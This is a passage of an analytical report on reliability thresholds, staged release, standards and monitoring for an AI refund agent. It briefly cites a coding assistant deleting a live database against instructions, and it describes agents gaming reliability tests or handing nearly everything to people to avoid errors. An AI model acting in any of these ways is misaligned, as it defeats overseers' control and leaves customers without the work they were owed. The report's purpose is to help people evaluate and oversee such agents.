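Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. The earlier formula leads to the same conclusion, because greater autonomy usually means that fewer errors are caught. The table keeps the 50,000 requests and five tolerated errors but changes the checks:

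| Arrangement | Errors caught | Highest failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every refund | 95% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Software and staff check some refunds | 80% | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| The agent pays without any check | 0% | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. If the agent fails on 0.05% of refunds, a reviewer would see one error in about 2,000 and could easily start approving refunds without reading them. The company could lose much of the protection that review provides without changing its official procedure. Occasionally planting errors would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

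Autonomy can also make each error worse. An agent that can only issue refunds might pay someone twice, but one that can edit the customer database could damage thousands of accounts. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after being told not to. If the company gives its agent new powers, it should reconsider how many failures it tolerates, as well as what share of them it catches.

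A stricter limit may lead the company to keep slow manual work that customers dislike, or to spend money on tests that it could have spent on making errors easier to reverse. If staff can undo a mistake within minutes and with little harm to the customer, it makes sense to accept more mistakes.

### Targets from aviation and industrial safety

Safety engineers have set numerical targets for decades. In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. The targets are looser for less serious failures, which regulators classify as hazardous, major or minor.

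IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target depends on how often the safety function has to act:

| Level | Acts at most once a year: chance of dangerous failure each time | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
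| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues incorrectly state that SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵. For a function that rarely acts, the SIL 4 band runs from 10⁻⁵ up to a limit of 10⁻⁴. For one that acts often, the upper limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour, a thousand times stricter than 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A per-request error rate can't be compared with a SIL target without accounting for how often the system acts. The refund agent's limit of 0.05%, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per request, is in the numerical range for SIL 3. But a SIL 3 function that acts once a year would have a dangerous failure less than once in 1,000 years on average, while the refund agent would make 25 errors a month. Even the five uncaught errors a month amount to about 0.007 per hour, nearly 700 times the loosest hourly limit in the table. A wrong refund isn't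 a dangerous failure as IEC 61508 defines it, so the company has no reason to meet these targets, but it also shouldn't describe its agent as SIL 3.

Nobody demonstrates the strictest targets by testing alone. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead combine tests with backup systems, analysis of how parts can fail, and strict control over development. Two backups that each fail one time in 100,000 would fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent. Different language models often make the same errors, so adding a second model may provide much less protection.

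These targets also require a clear definition of failure, known operating conditions and a good estimate of what the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents still lack all three, since they encounter unpredictable requests and their software and data keep changing. A refund agent with a few permitted actions comes much closer to meeting these requirements than a general assistant that browses the web, so a numerical limit is more meaningful for the refund agent.

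### What laws and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. In the instructions for use, providers must state their systems' accuracy and how they measured it. The article directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

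An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. An agent that handles subscription refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides who receives public benefits could.

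The planned European standard on robustness is at an early stage. Germany's standards body, DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of its project for this part in its *AI trustworthiness framework* listing. The part on logging had already gone out for comment in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the part on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector". If the robustness part is equally general, it is unlikely to contain a pass mark that a refund agent or a clinic could use. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular fields, along with a shared collection of tests that companies can update as they learn.

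The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) covers neural networks, including language models. It requires testers to set a threshold before the assessment, justify it for the task and context, and compare it with the drop in performance or the share of failed tests. They must also evaluate each part of the system's domain against its own threshold, and test perturbations separately and in meaningful combinations. The draft gives typos as one example of a perturbation. Its rules for choosing thresholds don't include a universal number.

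The draft lets a company that sets no threshold at the start choose one during development based on the system's baseline performance, which could tempt it to pick a number the system already meets. The draft's pass rule also compares the measured failure rate with the threshold without mentioning the uncertainty in that rate. Taken literally, this would let an agent with no failures in 100 trials pass a 0.05% limit, although its true failure rate could be nearly 3%. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO still listed it as under development in mid-2026.

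NIST's guidance is voluntary and also focuses on methods, without giving companies a general pass mark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on NIST's draft guide to running and reporting tests of language models and agents. Princeton University's response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urged the agency to make reliability a goal of evaluation alongside accuracy. A later framework from NIST (2026) is meant to be adapted to each application because requirements and methods vary so much.

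A company therefore has to defend its own threshold. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, reflects this. It has a yes-or-no item for whether a company has completed and recorded its robustness tests, but leaves whether its accuracy thresholds suit the intended use to judgment. The calculation of tolerated failures, requests and catch rate would give an auditor concrete figures to examine.

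### Release in stages

The company doesn't have to prove that the agent is ready for 50,000 requests a month before it handles any. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a restricted pilot to full use. They leave the scores to each organization, but the harm formula can supply them. With five tolerated errors a month and 80% caught, the limits are:

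| Stage | Requests per month | Highest failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 | 2.5% | 120 |
| Partial release | 10,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| Full release | 50,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |

Each stage can provide evidence for the next. If staff check every refund in the pilot, the company gets 1,000 real trials a month, with the typos and pasted forms that customers send. These trials may represent the input mix better than any test set, as long as the company picks pilot customers at random and doesn't rely on volunteers.

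The limits keep the total harm constant, but they expose each pilot customer to more risk. At the 2.5% limit, a customer would have a 0.5% chance of an uncaught error, 50 times the chance after full release. The company should therefore check more of the pilot refunds, or compensate customers promptly for any errors.

### Tuning to the test

Any fixed test gives developers an incentive to improve the score without improving the agent. If the company fixes every failure in its test set and reruns the same test, the agent may pass because it now handles those particular messages. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could game reliability scores this way to justify releasing an agent too early. An agent could also avoid errors by sending nearly everything to a person, so the test should count unnecessary handovers too.

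Even with new messages for each test, a company that tests many versions of an agent may pass one by luck. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures. If the company tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company should instead choose one version using development data, then test it once on messages the developers have never seen. If that version fails and the developers change it, the company should use new messages for the next test and report how many attempts it made.

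NIST has started a program in which developers submit models for testing on data they can't see, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This makes it harder to train on the answers, but a public program's tests can't represent every company's customers. NIST's ARIA program adds field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Field tests may reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a test set.

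### Retesting and monitoring

The original result applies only to the system the company tested. A new model, a change to the standing instructions or a different format for account records could affect how the agent handles wording. Even moving the same model to different hardware can change its numerical calculations, so the ISO draft recommends checking that the model still meets its thresholds.

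After an update, the company can run the old and new versions on the same messages and look at which results changed. Suppose the new version fixes three failures and introduces nine. McNemar's test gives about a 15% chance of a split at least this uneven if neither version is better, so the company couldn't conclude either that the update made things worse or that it was safe. The new version still has to meet the original limit, either in a full test or by going through the release stages again.

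The company also has to monitor the agent after release, because the mix of inputs can change even if the agent doesn't. The ISO draft requires regular tests on newly collected, representative data, with the same thresholds as before release and more frequent checks for riskier uses. The European Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

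Randomly checking refunds would be a slow way to notice a problem. At a failure rate of 0.05%, a sample of 1,000 refunds would contain at least one error only about 40% of the time. If the rate doubled, the sample would contain one error on average, which wouldn't look alarming.

The errors that the checks catch are a better warning sign. If the failure rate is at the limit, the checks should catch about 20 errors a month. If the company investigates whenever they catch more than 30, it will have a false alarm about once every six years, but a 94% chance of noticing in any month when the failure rate has doubled. During an investigation, it can return to the previous version or have staff approve every refund.

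A fall in the number of caught errors is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the staff may have stopped looking carefully. If the company keeps planting errors and the staff still find 80% of them, the agent has probably improved.
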